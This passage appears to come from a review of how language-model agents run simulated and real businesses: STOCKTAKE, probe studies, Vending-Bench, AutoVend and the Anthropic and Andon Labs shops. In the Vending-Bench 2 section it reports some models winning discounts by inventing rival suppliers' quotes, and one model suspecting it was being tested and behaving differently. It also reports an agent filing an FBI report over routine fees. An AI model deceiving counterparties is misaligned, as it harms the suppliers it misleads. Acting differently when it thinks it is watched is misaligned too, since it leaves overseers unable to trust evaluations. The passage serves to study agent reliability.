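Each week the agent reads the symptoms, may use extra measures such as air freight, places an order, and writes a rationale. A second model, GPT-5-mini, reads the rationale and lists which of the six causes the agent describes as a current problem. Deb and Krishnan compare this list with the actual causes, so they can check the agent's diagnosis separately from its costs.

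The disruptions in each of 50 scenarios were fixed before any agent played. The agent's actions change how much a port jam costs but never when it happens. Other ordering policies can therefore be tested on the same 26 weeks of disruptions, and two served as comparisons.

The first is a simple ordering rule that ignores all symptoms. Every week it orders enough to bring the stock on hand and at sea up to a fixed target of about 93 units (20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4). The target covers average sales of 20 units a week over four weeks, three for shipping and one between orders, plus a safety margin. The margin is based on the standard deviation of weekly demand, which is 4 units, and a multiplier of 1.67 that comes from the costs. Since a missed sale costs 20 dollars and a spare unit costs 1 dollar a week, it pays to hold enough stock to meet demand 20 times out of 21.

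The second is a Bayesian reference that uses only the information available to the agent. It keeps a probability for every state of each hidden cause and updates them each week. For example, when the canal is in its warning state, it has a 50 percent chance of closing each week and a 20 percent chance of a false alarm. A closure and a false alarm both make the ship counts crash, so after a crash the probability of a real closure is 0.5/0.7, or 71 percent. If the counts are still down a week later, the closure is real. The reference samples about 200 possible futures from its probabilities, estimates what each action on a short menu would cost in each future, and chooses the cheapest.

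The skill score places the agent between the two:

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference).

In one scenario, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference cost an average of $6,932 over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5's decisions cost $8,539. Its skill score was (9,101 − 8,539)/(9,101 − 6,932) = 562/2,169, or 0.26, meaning that it saved about a quarter as much as the reference did, compared with the simple rule. A negative score means the agent would have done better to ignore every symptom and follow the simple rule.

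### Similar diagnoses, different costs

Deb and Krishnan tested four models in July 2026. Each scenario contained several episodes of trouble, 283 in total. The last column of the table counts only weeks in which the agent correctly named an active problem.

| Model | Episodes detected | Mean delay, weeks | Mean skill | Median skill | Scenarios cheaper than the simple rule | Diagnosed weeks in which stock ran out |
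| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

The four models each detected 84 to 88 percent of the episodes, usually in the first week, but their mean skill ranged from −0.23 to 0.62. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models recognize what is wrong but fail at acting on it.

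The difference in costs is real, although the means exaggerate it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which beat the simple rule in more than half of the scenarios but lost heavily in some of the others. The evidence that the models diagnosed the problems equally well is weaker. The detection rate doesn't count false alarms, so a model that listed all six problems every week would detect every episode immediately. A correct label also doesn't show that the agent understood the problem. "Demand" counts as correct whether the agent expects a four-week promotion or a lasting decline, even though these call for opposite orders.

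### Too little and too much

Claude Sonnet 5's run in the scenario with a skill of 0.26 is an example of under-response. The port was jammed from week 17 to week 24, and demand rose from week 20. In week 16 the agent noticed the growing delays and skipped its sea order to wait until conditions "hopefully ease". By week 22 it had no stock, but it wrote that it had 104 units in transit, enough for four or five weeks, and ordered nothing. Those units were stuck behind the jam it had described. The shelves stayed empty from week 21 to week 24, which cost 660 to 823 dollars a week.

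The worst decision came early, because a sea order in week 16 or soon after would have been much more useful than one in week 22. The later order would have arrived in week 25 at best, when the port cleared and the 104 units landed anyway, and the simulation ended a week after that. The reference kept placing modest orders throughout the jam. Despite the mistake, the agent's total cost was 562 dollars lower than that of the simple rule, which ignored the symptoms.

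DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the opposite when the canal closed in weeks 4 and 5 of another scenario. It recognized the closure in week 4, locked in its freight rate for four weeks, flew units in and ordered 80 more when 117 were already in transit. The 197 units would cover nearly ten weeks of normal sales. In week 6 it correctly reported that the canal was reopening, but it had already paid for these measures. Costs stayed between 610 and 814 dollars a week through week 8, and the run ended with a skill of −1.45.

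Deb and Krishnan suspect that over-response also explains the low overall scores of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, because these models had high costs without running out of stock more often than the others. They did not break down costs for these two models, but they did for Claude Sonnet 5. In each of the nine scenarios where it scored below 0, it spent more on air freight than the amount by which its costs exceeded the simple rule's. About nine in ten of those air orders coincided with a real disruption.

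That result shows how an agent can respond to a real problem and still waste money. Flying in a unit costs 15 dollars and prevents a loss of 20 if the shop would otherwise have missed the sale. It saves money only if the chance of missing the sale is above roughly 70 to 75 percent, depending on how much a leftover unit saves on a later order. The agent has to estimate that chance from the stock on hand, the likely length of the port jam and next week's demand, because knowing that the port is jammed is not enough.

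According to Deb and Krishnan, GPT-5.4 tended to underuse the extra measures. For example, in 63 percent of the scenarios with quality problems, it never paid for an inspection, although its rationales mentioned the problems. At the simulation's prices, though, skipping the inspection may have been correct. A batch of 20 units with 6 percent defects has 1.2 bad units on average, and an inspection saves about 70 percent of them, or 0.84 units. Each unit saved avoids 15 dollars in repairs and at most 20 dollars in missed sales, so the inspection is worth at most about 29 dollars and costs 40. It is worth buying only for batches of about 28 units or more. In 87 percent of the scenarios with a price spike, GPT-5.4 also never fixed its freight rate. This is a better example because fixing the rate is free, but it helps only if the agent does it before the spike.

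### How much of the shortfall is a failure to act?

In the scenarios with long port jams, each model ran out of stock in 34 to 43 percent of the weeks in which it had correctly named a problem. Deb and Krishnan point out a confound that weakens this as evidence of a knowing-doing gap. All four models ran out more often in weeks when they had diagnosed the trouble than in weeks when they had missed it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 34 and 19 percent across all scenarios. Diagnosis presumably doesn't cause shortages; severe trouble is easier to notice and also uses up more stock. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier, before there was anything to diagnose. The paper doesn't report how often the Bayesian reference ran out in the same weeks, which would be a useful comparison.

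The reference also has an advantage because it uses the true probabilities behind the simulation, such as the 85 percent chance that a jammed port stays jammed for another week. The agents read only a general description, from which they learn that the port can jam but not for how long. When Claude Sonnet 5 hoped for a quick recovery, it may have lacked information that the reference had. GPT-5.4's score of 0.62 instead of 1 therefore doesn't prove that it wasted 38 percent of the value of the information it had. A score below 0 is harder to explain by missing information, because the simple rule ignores the symptoms and relies mainly on costs, delivery times and average sales, which the agents' instructions also contain.

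Each model played each scenario only once, so nobody knows how much its score would vary between runs. The differences between the best and worst models over 50 scenarios are probably too large to be luck, but differences on a single scenario could easily be. An agent could also detect a problem without mentioning it in its written rationale, in which case its true detection rate would be higher than the reported one.

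### Beliefs inside the model

Two other studies from 2026 looked for beliefs inside the models as well as in their words. They used probes, simple formulas that researchers fit to predict a known fact from the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. If a probe also works on new prompts, those numbers contain information about the fact.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in games against an opponent that chose A or B with fixed probabilities. The prompt showed all payoffs and past moves, and the model answered with one letter. Given a belief about the opponent, the best response is the letter with the higher expected value.

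The probes estimated the opponent's habits more accurately than the models did when asked. A player that always chose the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model in about 95 percent of games, and a player that did the same with the model's stated beliefs would have outearned it about as often. Llama 3.1 earned only about a third of the possible improvement over random play. The best response to the probe's estimate would have earned nearly all of the rest as well.

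The 95 percent figure is less impressive than it seems. Sobotka and colleagues compared the best response with the model's average payoff over its own answer probabilities, so the best response scores higher whenever the model gives the worse letter any chance. They also drew the payoffs at random, and in about half of such games one letter has the higher payoff whatever the opponent does. Choosing correctly in those games only requires comparing two pairs of numbers in the prompt, so a model that picks the wrong letter hasn't failed to use its belief about the opponent.

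A preference for the letter A explains some of these failures. The models often chose A with more than 90 percent probability when it was the best response, but chose B with much lower probability when B was. The preference for A persisted even when A was no longer listed first. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but didn't reliably raise payoffs. That result counts against the idea that the models merely fail to retrieve information they encode, since here the prompt stated that information.

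These are mostly older or small models answering without visible reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues also tested the stated beliefs of GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model whose internal numbers they couldn't inspect. Its gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b in a maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They divided the loss from a bad move into two parts: the loss from acting against one's own beliefs, which they call the belief-action gap, and the loss from not knowing enough. Suppose a shop must stock either umbrellas, which earn 100 dollars in rain and nothing otherwise, or sun hats, which earn 80 dollars in dry weather and nothing otherwise. If the manager believes the chance of rain is 60 percent, he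 should expect umbrellas to earn 60 dollars on average and hats 32. If he stocks hats anyway, he loses 28 dollars by acting against his own belief. If he knew the weather in advance, he would average 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92 dollars, which is 32 dollars more than umbrellas earn on average, so he loses those 32 dollars by not knowing the weather.

In the maze, letting the model reason before it moved reduced the belief-action gap from 0.467 to 0.268. But the loss from not knowing rose from 0.214 to 0.314, because the probes located the model's position less accurately after it had reasoned. Reasoning therefore seemed to improve how the model used its beliefs more than it improved the beliefs themselves.

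This depends on knowing what the model values, which Okcu and colleagues had to infer from its moves. The inferred values predicted only 29 percent of its moves in new positions without reasoning and 45 percent with reasoning, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among four directions. A poor estimate of the values makes sensible moves look inconsistent, so some of the improvement with reasoning may come from a better estimate. The clearest evidence doesn't depend on the estimate. The model walked into a wall three times, although it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately about the same position. These cases show that the failure can happen, but not that it is common.

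### Will, calculation or measurement?

Philosophers use "weakness of will" for acting against one's own judgment about what is best. Gemma 2 came closest to this when it gave the untried buttons the highest priority and then pressed green. But its reply included a reason for pressing green, so it may just have reasoned badly after a good start. The importer's agents don't fit the description. Claude Sonnet 5 made the wrong plan after a correct diagnosis, but it followed that plan. It wrote that it needed no more stock and ordered none.

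Some of the gap is certainly due to measurement. STOCKTAKE gives an agent credit for naming a problem without checking whether the agent judged its size or duration correctly. Probes have a different weakness, because they can detect information that is present in a model but doesn't affect its choices. When Sobotka and colleagues altered the models' internal numbers to change the models' belief about the opponent, the moves shifted in the expected direction in about 70 percent of the simple games, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The effect was weaker or absent in the poker and word games.

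Written reasoning had a stronger effect in the maze. Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b and added a sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct. The model always switched when it had been less than 70 percent sure of its original move, and it switched 62.5 percent of the time when it had been at least 95 percent sure. But it typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning, and it rarely corrected a belief when it changed its mind. An agent's rationale can therefore influence its action even if the agent wrote much of it after choosing.

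Most of the remaining evidence suggests a failure of calculation. The agents recognized the jam or the closure but misjudged how much stock to order or how much protection to buy. This would also explain why GPT-5.4 mini's gap reappeared with a third action, and why stating the belief in the prompt didn't reliably help the older models. Gemma 2 is an exception, because identifying the buttons it hadn't tried required no arithmetic.

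An experiment could separate bad calculation from bad beliefs. Each week, the importer's agent would give a probability for each state of the six hidden causes. Software would pass these probabilities to the part of the Bayesian reference that chooses orders, then place the orders it chose. If costs fell almost to the reference's level, the agent's beliefs were good enough and it had failed to turn them into good orders. If costs stayed high, the diagnoses that had seemed correct were too vague or inaccurate to be useful. Sobotka and colleagues did the equivalent for their two-letter games. They computed the best response to the models' stated beliefs, and it earned more than the models did.

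A firm could order stock the same way, using a model to read the emails and port reports and a formula to set the quantities. The formula would require figures for how long port jams last and how much a missed sale costs. Deb and Krishnan could look these up because they had written the simulation, but a firm would have to estimate them from its own records.

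## Simulated businesses run for months

A simulated business is a computer model of a firm, with invented or data-based customers, that an agent runs for simulated weeks or months. STOCKTAKE's importer sells one product, and the agent's instructions state what a missed sale costs. In other simulated businesses, the agent has to find out more for itself by looking up suppliers, costs and past sales. It never sees the formula that determines demand, only what customers bought at the prices it charged.

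Models have become much better at running simulated businesses since early 2025, when nearly all of them stopped selling partway through. The leading models of late 2026 reliably make money in these simulations. But in a test that compared five of them with an ordinary ordering formula, four earned less than the formula.

### How rare errors add up

Some mistakes in running a business affect later decisions, unlike in a budget experiment, where a mistake in round 3 has no effect on the budget in round 4. For example, an agent might write a wrong delivery time in its notes and plan around it for months.

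Suppose, for illustration, that an agent has a 0.5 percent chance of making a lasting error on any given day, independently of other days. Its chance of making at least one in a year is 1 − 0.995^365, or about 84 percent. At the same error rate per round, the chance over the 25 rounds of a budget experiment is only about 12 percent. A short test can miss a serious weakness because such an agent would usually look almost flawless for a month. For the yearly risk to be 10 percent, the daily chance would have to be about 0.03 percent.

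The calculation assumes that the agent never corrects the error. If it corrects the error after a week, it loses only a week's profit, so its ability to recover matters as much as its error rate. In the first well-known simulation of this kind, models recovered badly.

### Vending-Bench and the early collapses

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave an agent 500 dollars and a vending machine with 12 slots, and charged it a fee of 2 dollars a day. The agent had to find wholesalers through a search engine, order by email, stock the machine and set prices. GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies. It also generated a reference price for each product, the usual daily sales at that price, and how strongly sales respond to price changes. The simulation then adjusted sales for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the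 agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

Each model was meant to play five times, and results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907 and GPT-4o only $335. One person, who played for five hours, finished with $844. That person got through only 67 simulated days and gained about $5 a day, while o3-mini gained roughly $4 a day but finished with more because it played for more days.

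Many of the failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of the delivery date its supplier had confirmed, before the goods had arrived. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. Instead, in one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and reported the charges, 24 dollars in total, to the FBI as a cybercrime. In another run, o3-mini began to describe its actions instead of carrying them out, and didn't use a tool again for about 1,300 messages.

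Backlund and Petersson asked whether the models collapsed because they ran out of memory. The software passed each model only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it looked up in its own notes. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped had a correlation of only 0.17 with the average day on which this memory filled up. Without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. That model stopped selling on day 25 but didn't fill its memory until day 111. Its figures probably come from a single run, because its average and worst scores are identical.

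Other results are better evidence that a full memory wasn't the whole problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before its own filled. GPT-4o mini did better with a memory of 10,000 tokens than with 30,000 or 60,000. Long histories may have made mistakes more likely, but judging from the transcripts, runs seem to have collapsed because models misjudged a situation and didn't check it again.

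### A year with one machine

That experiment and the models it tested are now obsolete. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes its successor, in which the agent still starts with 500 dollars and pays 2 dollars a day but runs the machine for a full year. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. (Andon Labs, the company Backlund and Petersson founded, also puts agents in charge of real shops.) Some suppliers now overcharge or deliver something other than what they offered. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, so unsold stock counts for nothing.

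These selected scores from September 2026 come from that leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Final balance | Gain per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
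| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | $13 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | −$1 |

Small differences in this ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5 is 245 dollars ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, but the reported margins on the two scores are 2,094 and 1,181 dollars. Model fees also affect the gap at the top. They come to 810 dollars a year for GPT-6 Astra and 104 for GPT-6 Sol, which reduces Astra's lead from 1,087 dollars to 381.

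According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices on stock by bargaining or finding better suppliers. Some also got discounts by inventing quotes from rival suppliers. The early collapses therefore no longer explain much of the difference among the top models, and purchasing skill seems to explain more.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could make about 63,000 dollars in a year, four times what the top-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, made. This figure is an estimate of what a strategy could earn, not the result of a person playing for a year, so Epoch AI goes too far in concluding that the best models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. The only person in the original experiment did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the estimate's assumptions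 about prices and sales are right, it does show that there is a lot of room for improvement in the simulation.

Newer models may also recognize the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout the year that it was in an evaluation. It recalled from the paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales, which matches Backlund and Petersson's description of their demand model. The model assumed that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were part of the test. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices, and it came 12th.

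The model remembered the paper but didn't score high, perhaps because knowing that a demand formula exists helps little without the numbers in it. Its suspicion may have made it too cautious, but a comparison with its predecessor doesn't suggest that this did much harm. If the September scores still stood, 12th place would mean a balance above roughly $7,500, well ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The larger problem is predicting how a model will treat real suppliers, since it may treat suppliers differently when it thinks they are fake.

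### Twenty machines against a formula

Vending-Bench 2 shows how much money a model made, but it has no rule-based baseline, meaning a fixed formula for ordering or pricing to compare the model against. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides one. Its simulation, published in October, puts an agent in charge of 20 vending machines in Shanghai for 180 days. The machines are in factories, campuses, apartment buildings, offices, and hotels and sports venues, and customers' tastes differ by type of site.

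In AutoVend, the agent starts with 40,000 yuan, empty shelves and a catalog of 1,372 products. Orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse, where each unit costs 0.03 yuan a day to store. Taking goods from the warehouse to the machines costs 35 yuan per machine per day, so visiting all 20 machines once costs 700 yuan, about three quarters of what the baseline earns in an average day. Goods expire after 30 or 90 days, and selling an expired item brings a fine of 1,000 yuan. The final score is net assets, meaning cash plus the purchase cost of all unexpired stock. In RetailBench, another 2026 simulation, the agent runs a supermarket where goods also age and arrive after a delay, but filling a shelf doesn't require a trip.

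The baseline uses only information available to the agents. It estimates the average and variability of sales from the past 30 days, then sets a stock target for each product. The target comes from the same kind of calculation as STOCKTAKE's simple rule, which weighs lost sales against storage and spoilage. The baseline restocks the machines once a week, favors products that have sold well, and tests whether small price changes raise gross profit.

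Five models each played three times at the highest reasoning level available. Shi and colleagues report average net assets, so the profit is that figure minus the starting 40,000 yuan.

| Manager | Net assets, thousand yuan | Standard deviation | Profit relative to baseline | Average share of shelf space filled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 | 158% | 89% |
| Rule-based baseline | 211 | – | 100% | 65% |
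| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 | 63% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 | 55% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 | 37% | 32% |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 | 30% | 42% |

All three runs of GPT-6.1 Sol beat the baseline, and none of the other 12 runs did. All 15 runs still made a profit, ending with more than the 40,000 yuan they started with. An agent that did nothing would have paid 14,400 yuan in machine fees and ended with 25,600. The four weaker models earned 30 to 63 percent of what a formula would have earned.

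Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned little, even though it wasted only 0.16 percent of its stock, the lowest rate of any model, and made the most gross profit per yuan tied up in inventory. It did well on both measures because it held very little stock. Its machines were completely empty on a quarter of all machine-days, at times while suitable products sat in the warehouse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's machines were almost never empty, but it wasted more stock than any other model and sometimes sent staff out when there was little to restock. For example, it visited one campus machine on two consecutive days, although the machine had earned only 5 yuan in between, and paid 35 yuan on the second visit to add four items.

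Shi and colleagues also rank the models by earnings per dollar of computing cost, which puts DeepSeek V4.1 Flash far ahead and GPT-6.1 Sol last. An owner should give this ranking little weight, because the computing costs were small compared with the difference in earnings. Judging from their figures, a run cost about 240 dollars (some 1,700 yuan) with GPT-6.1 Sol and about 3 dollars with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but GPT-6.1 Sol earned about 175,000 yuan more.

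### The best earner had the worst prices

GPT-6.1 Sol was by far the worst at pricing. Shi and colleagues estimated how much more gross profit each model would have made with better prices but the same products and stock. The shortfall was 30 yuan per machine per day for GPT-6.1 Sol, between 1 and 4 yuan for the other models, and 4 yuan for the baseline. Over 20 machines and 180 days, GPT-6.1 Sol's shortfall adds up to about 109,000 yuan, as much as GLM-5.3-Flash's entire profit.

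The way the simulation generates demand may explain this. Each product has an attraction, which rises with its popularity and with how full the machine is. It falls as the price rises:

attraction = popularity × √(filled share of machine) × (price / reference price)^(−ε),

leaving out the effects of weather and of nearly sold-out products. The elasticity ε is between 2.4 and 3.5, depending on the site. Adding up the attractions of all products in a machine gives W. Average daily demand is then proportional to

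U × W / (U + W),

where U is a constant for each machine. When W is small compared with U, doubling it nearly doubles demand. When W is large, demand is already close to its ceiling of U and hardly changes.

If W is 1 for a full machine with the most popular products at reference prices, then U is about 0.03 and W for a typical real machine is about 0.064, based on Shi and colleagues' figures. If ε is 3 and the agent doubles every price, the largest increase the simulation allows, every attraction falls to an eighth of its previous value. Demand drops by 69 percent in the typical machine but only 17 percent in the full one. A drink that costs the operator 3 yuan and used to sell for 5 now sells for 10, so it earns 7 yuan instead of 2. Gross profit therefore rises by less than a tenth in the typical machine and nearly triples in the full one.

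An agent with well-stocked machines loses far more by charging too little. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best pricing score, but its shelves were mostly empty, so even perfect prices would have earned it little more. GPT-6.1 Sol filled its machines with popular products but probably charged too little for them. The baseline chose products slightly better than GPT-6.1 Sol did and still had a small shortfall, perhaps because it kept testing prices, and perhaps because it had less stock on the shelves that it could have sold at higher prices.

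Scores for separate skills can therefore be misleading when an agent's earlier decisions determine how hard its later ones are. In AutoVend, a model that had stocked its machines badly faced an easier pricing problem than one that had stocked them well, whereas every participant in a budget experiment faces the same prices and budgets.

### Months of feedback, and slower growth

Shi and colleagues found that net assets grew more slowly in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45 in 13 of the 15 runs, and on average for every model. Growth slowed even though the agents had months of sales records by the later period, compared with two weeks of them at the start of the earlier one.

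The slowdown doesn't prove that the agents got worse at managing, because the simulation begins on January 1 and the comparison is between midwinter, including the Chinese New Year holiday, and late spring, when customers want different things. Shi and colleagues raise the same caveat. But accounts from individual runs suggest that the agents caused some of the slowdown. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made more gross profit in the later period but lost most of the increase to storage and visits.

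In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times between days 136 and 169. Some of the products needed restocking, but others hadn't sold at all during those weeks. The agent had 2,158 units of one such product in the warehouse and ordered 80 more. Storing that product alone cost about 65 yuan a day, compared with 80 yuan in daily fees for the whole network of machines. The 0.5 percent illustration describes this kind of lasting error, though here it came from repeating an order that had once made sense, not from anything dramatic.

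The scoring rule made this mistake hard to detect from net assets. Unexpired stock counts at its purchase cost, so a warehouse full of unsellable snacks lowers net assets only through rent until the snacks expire. Stock with a 90-day life that arrived in the second half of the run still counted in full at the end, so the final scores may overstate how well agents that hoarded goods performed. Vending-Bench 2 avoids this problem by counting only cash.

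GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an error without learning from it. On day 163 it tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when only three units were left. The simulation rejected the requests, and the agent sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it made the same four impossible requests and fixed them in the same way. It could have recorded the problem in its notebook. Shi and colleagues present these cases as examples and don't estimate how common such errors were.

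### How much a loss to the baseline means

Three runs per model are enough to separate GPT-6.1 Sol from the other four, but not to rank those four. Kimi K3's results varied so much that a few more runs could easily move it from last place to third. All runs also used the same simulated world, with the same product popularity and random seed. The baseline's result varied by only about 1 percent when Shi and colleagues changed the seed, so the seed probably matters little for a steady policy, but nobody has shown the same for the agents.

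AutoVend also tests agents on the kind of problem that formulas handle best. Its supplier has fixed prices and sends no emails, customers don't complain, and almost every decision is about a quantity or a price. Operations researchers have worked on such problems for more than 70 years. An inventory formula couldn't play Vending-Bench 2 by itself, because it couldn't find a wholesaler or argue about a refund. The AutoVend result is therefore a good reason not to let most of these models set order quantities unaided, but much weaker evidence about whether they could do the rest of a manager's job.

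Shi and colleagues wrote both the baseline and the simulation, which may have given the baseline another advantage. The baseline assumes that sales fluctuate around an average it can estimate from the last 30 days, and the simulation generates sales in much that way. A real firm might face a new competitor next door or a supplier that doubles its delivery time. Running the unchanged baseline through a few such shocks would show how much of its lead over the four weaker models depends on stable conditions. The agents might adapt better than a formula, although Kimi K3's repeated orders give some reason to doubt it.

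Demand is the hardest part to get right. Shi and colleagues based theirs on 220,128 sales from 99 real machines over six months. Their demand model predicted total sales in eight held-out weeks to within 0.7 percent. For individual machines in individual weeks, the errors added up to 47 percent of sales, compared with 56 percent when assuming that each machine would repeat its recent average. However, they chose the price elasticities themselves and didn't check them against real customers. A real owner who doubled every price in a well-stocked machine would probably lose more than 17 percent of her sales, especially with a shop nearby. GPT-6.1 Sol's pricing shortfall and part of every agent's profit depend on these elasticities.

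In the original Vending-Bench, a language model generated the demand figures. The 63,000-dollar estimate for its successor would require a gross profit of about 173 dollars a day from one machine, or 58 sales a day even at 3 dollars of profit per item. The 99 Chinese machines averaged about 12 sales a day. A machine near the San Francisco waterfront may well be busier than one in a Shanghai apartment building, but the simulated balances are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a model would earn from a real machine.

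## Real shops and cafés run by agents

In a field deployment, an agent runs a business with real money, goods and people, and has to deal with things that simulations leave out, such as alcohol licenses, locked doors and customers who lie for fun. The best-documented cases come from Anthropic, which hosted the first shop in its office, and from Andon Labs, which has since opened a store and a café. Most of these businesses lost money, but some of the losses came from costs the agents didn't choose. Anthropic's shop began to make money after the company changed how the shop worked.

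| Business | Start | Model | Latest reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic office shop, phase one | Spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money over about a month |
| Anthropic office shops, phase two | 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by December 2025 |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | 2025 | Claude | Gave away its stock and lost hundreds of dollars |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $60,000 of $100,000 left in September 2026 |
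| Andon Café, Stockholm | April 2026 | Gemini, later GPT-5.5 | 18,486 of 300,000 kronor left in June 2026 |

### A fridge in Anthropic's office

The first shop, in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. Its goal, set in the system prompt, was to make a profit. The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and chat on Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

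The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes, which an employee had requested as a joke. Other employees wanted them too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid because it quoted prices without checking their cost. It also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It kept charging $3 for Coke Zero even after a customer pointed out that the employee fridge next to it had the same drink for free.

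Most of these mistakes had little to do with forecasting demand, the hardest part of the simulated businesses. Selling a cube below cost loses money regardless of demand, and a simple check of the sale price against the purchase price would have prevented the loss.

Claudius's discounts look more like the knowing-doing gap. An employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25 percent employee discount when almost all its customers were employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Gemma 2 had contradicted itself within a single reply, whereas Claudius may have lost track of its plan, since days of other messages came in between and the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once. Anthropic names memory as a major problem and also suspects that training the model to be helpful made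 it too quick to grant requests.

Claudius also had an episode like the early collapses in Vending-Bench. On March 31, 2025, it invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or why it ended.

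### Newer models, new tools and a second boss

By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Together, the machines had sold just over $14,000 worth of goods. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly intervened.

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" at which everything cost a dollar, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It also offered 50 dollars of store credit for a dollar. A customer asked for a thousand of these credits, and the agent let him pay the 1,000-dollar bill with the credit he was buying. The agent estimated that filling the happy-hour orders would cost about 493,000 dollars and that they had brought in 40 dollars. Someone asked whether the promotion was financially viable, and the agent canceled the orders after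 asking Andon Labs for guidance. Andon Labs has found that reminding an agent of its profit goal often helps.

A second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the office shop changed that year. As the second phase went on, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic had replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, but it had also changed many other things:

- Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, and it had a proper database of customers and orders.
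- It could compare suppliers with a web browser and collect payment before ordering.
- It had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them.
- A second agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and approved financial decisions.
- A third agent designed custom merchandise, such as T-shirts and stress balls.
- The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to offices in New York and London.

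Because these changes overlapped, the results can't show how much each one contributed. The newer model was probably not enough by itself, because Claude Sonnet 4 also ran the happy hour. Anthropic considers the forced research among the most useful changes, which is plausible because it directly prevents the mistake behind the cube losses. Some of the profit also came from custom merchandise, which the first shop didn't sell, so not all of the profit reflects better management of snacks and drinks. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

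Seymour Cash, the second boss, may have done more harm than good. After it took over, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A 25 percent discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2.50, while a full refund costs it $10. Cash denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents also exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, which probably explains why it had many of the same weaknesses.

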